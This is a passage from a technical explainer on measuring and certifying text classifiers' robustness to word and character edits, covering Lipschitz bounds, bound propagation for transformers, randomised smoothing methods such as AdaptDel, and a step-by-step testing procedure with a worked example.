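- A transformer normally reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One typo can split a word into different tokens and change their number, and nobody has worked out a limit on how far this moves the input.
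- Transformers that read single characters avoid this problem but perform poorly on some classification tasks.
- An ordinary transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no G to divide the margin by.

The last problem comes from self-attention, the step in which a transformer computes how strongly each token should influence the others. Self-attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so both are uncertain, whereas a convolutional layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights.

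The same multiplication loosens interval-style bounds. If two numbers q and k each lie between 0 and 2, their product is never more than 2q and never more than 2k. A method that always uses 2q is exact when q is 0, but when q is 2 and k is 0, it allows a product of 4 although the true value is 0. Taking the smaller of 2q and 2k would fix this case, but the smaller of two linear bounds isn't linear, and carrying such bounds through many layers takes exponentially more computation.

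In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found a way to use both limits without this growth. They rewrite the smaller of a and b as a − max(0, a − b), then apply the flat bounds that earlier researchers had developed for the function max(0, z). One version of their method picks the better bound by a simple rule. Another searches for the best bound, and it gave clearly tighter results than the previous leading method on most of 1,400 tests.

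Those tests covered ten small models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They moved the vectors of chosen words by a limited distance, which differs from making a typo. The certificate covers a synonym only if its vector falls within that distance, and it doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Liu, Zhang and Zhao describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

Other recent work tightens or extends bounds for synonym replacement. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and its successor *S-GBT* (2026) limit how much a network's output can grow as its inputs change, when an attacker may replace every word with a near neighbour. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval training to seven kinds of network, none of them transformers. They include LSTMs and Mamba, a newer design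 that also reads text in order. The paper checks certificates after thousands of tokens of neutral text and for neutral text of unlimited length.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a transformer because it does not use the network's internals. It builds a new classifier that makes many random changes to the text, runs the original network on each result and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and replaces them with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random.

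Deletion shows most clearly why this gives a proof. Suppose an attacker replaces r words, and the classifier deletes each word with probability p. With probability pʳ it deletes all the replaced words, and what remains is then exactly what would have remained of the original text. The attack can make a difference only in the other cases, so

P(correct label | edited text) ≥ P(correct label | original text) − (1 − pʳ)

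If p is 0.9 and the correct label has a probability of 0.95 on the original text, its probability is still at least 0.85 after one replaced word, 0.76 after two and 0.54 after five. After six, the bound falls to 0.48. With two labels, the bound must stay above 0.5 to guarantee the prediction, so the certificate covers five replaced words. Similar formulas cover inserted and deleted words.

Each edit here changes a whole word, which also removes the difficulty with tokens. *AdaptDel* deletes words before the text is split into tokens, so a typo counts as one replaced word however many tokens it changes. The certificate covers any replacement, including "good" with "bad", so it is stricter than a test of typos or synonyms. On some texts it is too strict, because one such replacement can change the correct label.

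The probabilities in the formula are estimates. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues use 1,000 random samples to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its probability, so certifying one text takes 5,000 runs of the classifier. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

An earlier smoothing method always deleted 90% of the words, which also removed much of the evidence for classification. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, RoBERTa was 69.25% accurate without smoothing and 58.57% accurate with this method, which certified an average of 0.75 word edits per review. *AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so it can keep more of the words in shorter ones. It raised the average to 0.99 edits, with 56.98% accuracy. Across four datasets, its two versions increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%.

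Smoothing can give much higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz method. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that a smoothed RoBERTa classifying news topics was 91.0% accurate on unedited texts, with certified accuracy of 84.7% at one token edit, 75.2% at two and 14.5% at five. The Lipschitz method certified 13.93% of news texts at two edits, but on a different network and with edits counted in characters rather than tokens.

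Their own contribution is a check that replaces most of the sampling. It runs the network on one randomly changed copy of the text and approves the answer if the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold on a few hundred sample texts so that, on average, the check approves an answer that an attacker has changed for no more than 5% of future texts. In their image tests, this cut the number of runs per input from 2,000 to 51, most of them needed to choose the label. On news, the check approved correct answers for 66.3% of texts at one inserted token and 43.6% at two.

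The 5% limit applies to the average, so an approved text may still have a failure. That may be acceptable for deciding which messages need a slower check, but these approvals can't be counted as certified accuracy.

### A testing procedure

A tester can combine these methods text by text. The steps below assume a test at order two.

1. **Search exhaustively at order one.** The first round of a full greedy search already does this. Set aside every text that fails.
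2. **Search exhaustively at order two on the texts with the smallest edit sets.** At 1,000 queries a second, a text with 100,000 permitted versions takes under two minutes. Choose the texts by the size of their edit sets, before looking at any order-two results.
3. **Run greedy search on those same texts.** The difference between the two scores is a direct measurement of what greedy search misses on this classifier.
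4. **Run the widest affordable search on the remaining texts**, as described in the previous section.
5. **Try to certify the texts that survive step 4.** For a small convolutional network, use interval bounds or the Lipschitz method. For a transformer, the practical choice is usually smoothing.
6. **Calculate both bounds.** The upper bound is the share of all texts that no search has broken. The lower bound is the share that passed an exhaustive search or received a certificate.

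The gap measured in step 3 may not hold for longer texts. Short texts are easier to break with one edit, as the exhaustive tests on news showed, and harder to certify. In the set of short film reviews, those certified by the Lipschitz method averaged 127 characters, while the rest averaged 98. A sample of short texts will therefore tend to make the classifier look less robust than it is on the whole collection, and the number of failures that greedy search misses may also differ.

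A certificate gives a valid lower bound on robust accuracy only if it covers every edit the test allows. It can cover other edits too. A certificate for keyboard replacements alone therefore can't be used for a test that also adds letters. The certificate and the test must also count edits the same way. A certificate for a Levenshtein distance of two covers two dropped letters but only one swap, because Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits.

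With smoothing, the tester must also run the attacks on the smoothed classifier. An upper bound for the original network and a lower bound for its smoothed version apply to different systems, so the true figure for either may lie outside the range between them. At 95% confidence per text, up to 50 of 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. With 4,000 samples, reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.1% per text lowers the estimated probabilities by only about one percentage point.

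Suppose a tester applies the procedure to a small convolutional network and 1,000 film reviews. The network labels 880 correctly, and 620 of those stay correct under any one edit. The tester exhaustively searches pairs of edits on 200 of the 620. This breaks 50 reviews and leaves 150, while greedy search breaks only 40 of the 50. Beam search fails to break 330 of the other 420, and the Lipschitz method certifies 90 of those 330. The upper bound on robust accuracy at two edits is (150 + 330) / 1,000 = 48.0%, and the lower bound is (150 + 90) / 1,000 = 24.0%.

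The published result should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 film reviews, drawn at random |
| Edit set | Drop, add or replace one inner letter; words of four or more letters; one edit per word |
| Order | 2 |
| Search | Exhaustive at order one; exhaustive at order two on 200 reviews; beam of width 8, ranked by margin, on the rest |
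| Budget | No limit per text; 26 million queries in total |
| Certificate | Lipschitz method, Levenshtein distance 2 |
| Accuracy, unedited | 88.0% |
| Robust accuracy, order one | 62.0%, exact |
| Robust accuracy, order two | Between 24.0% and 48.0% |

If no certificate suits the classifier, the exhaustively checked reviews still provide a lower bound, which in this example would be 15.0%.
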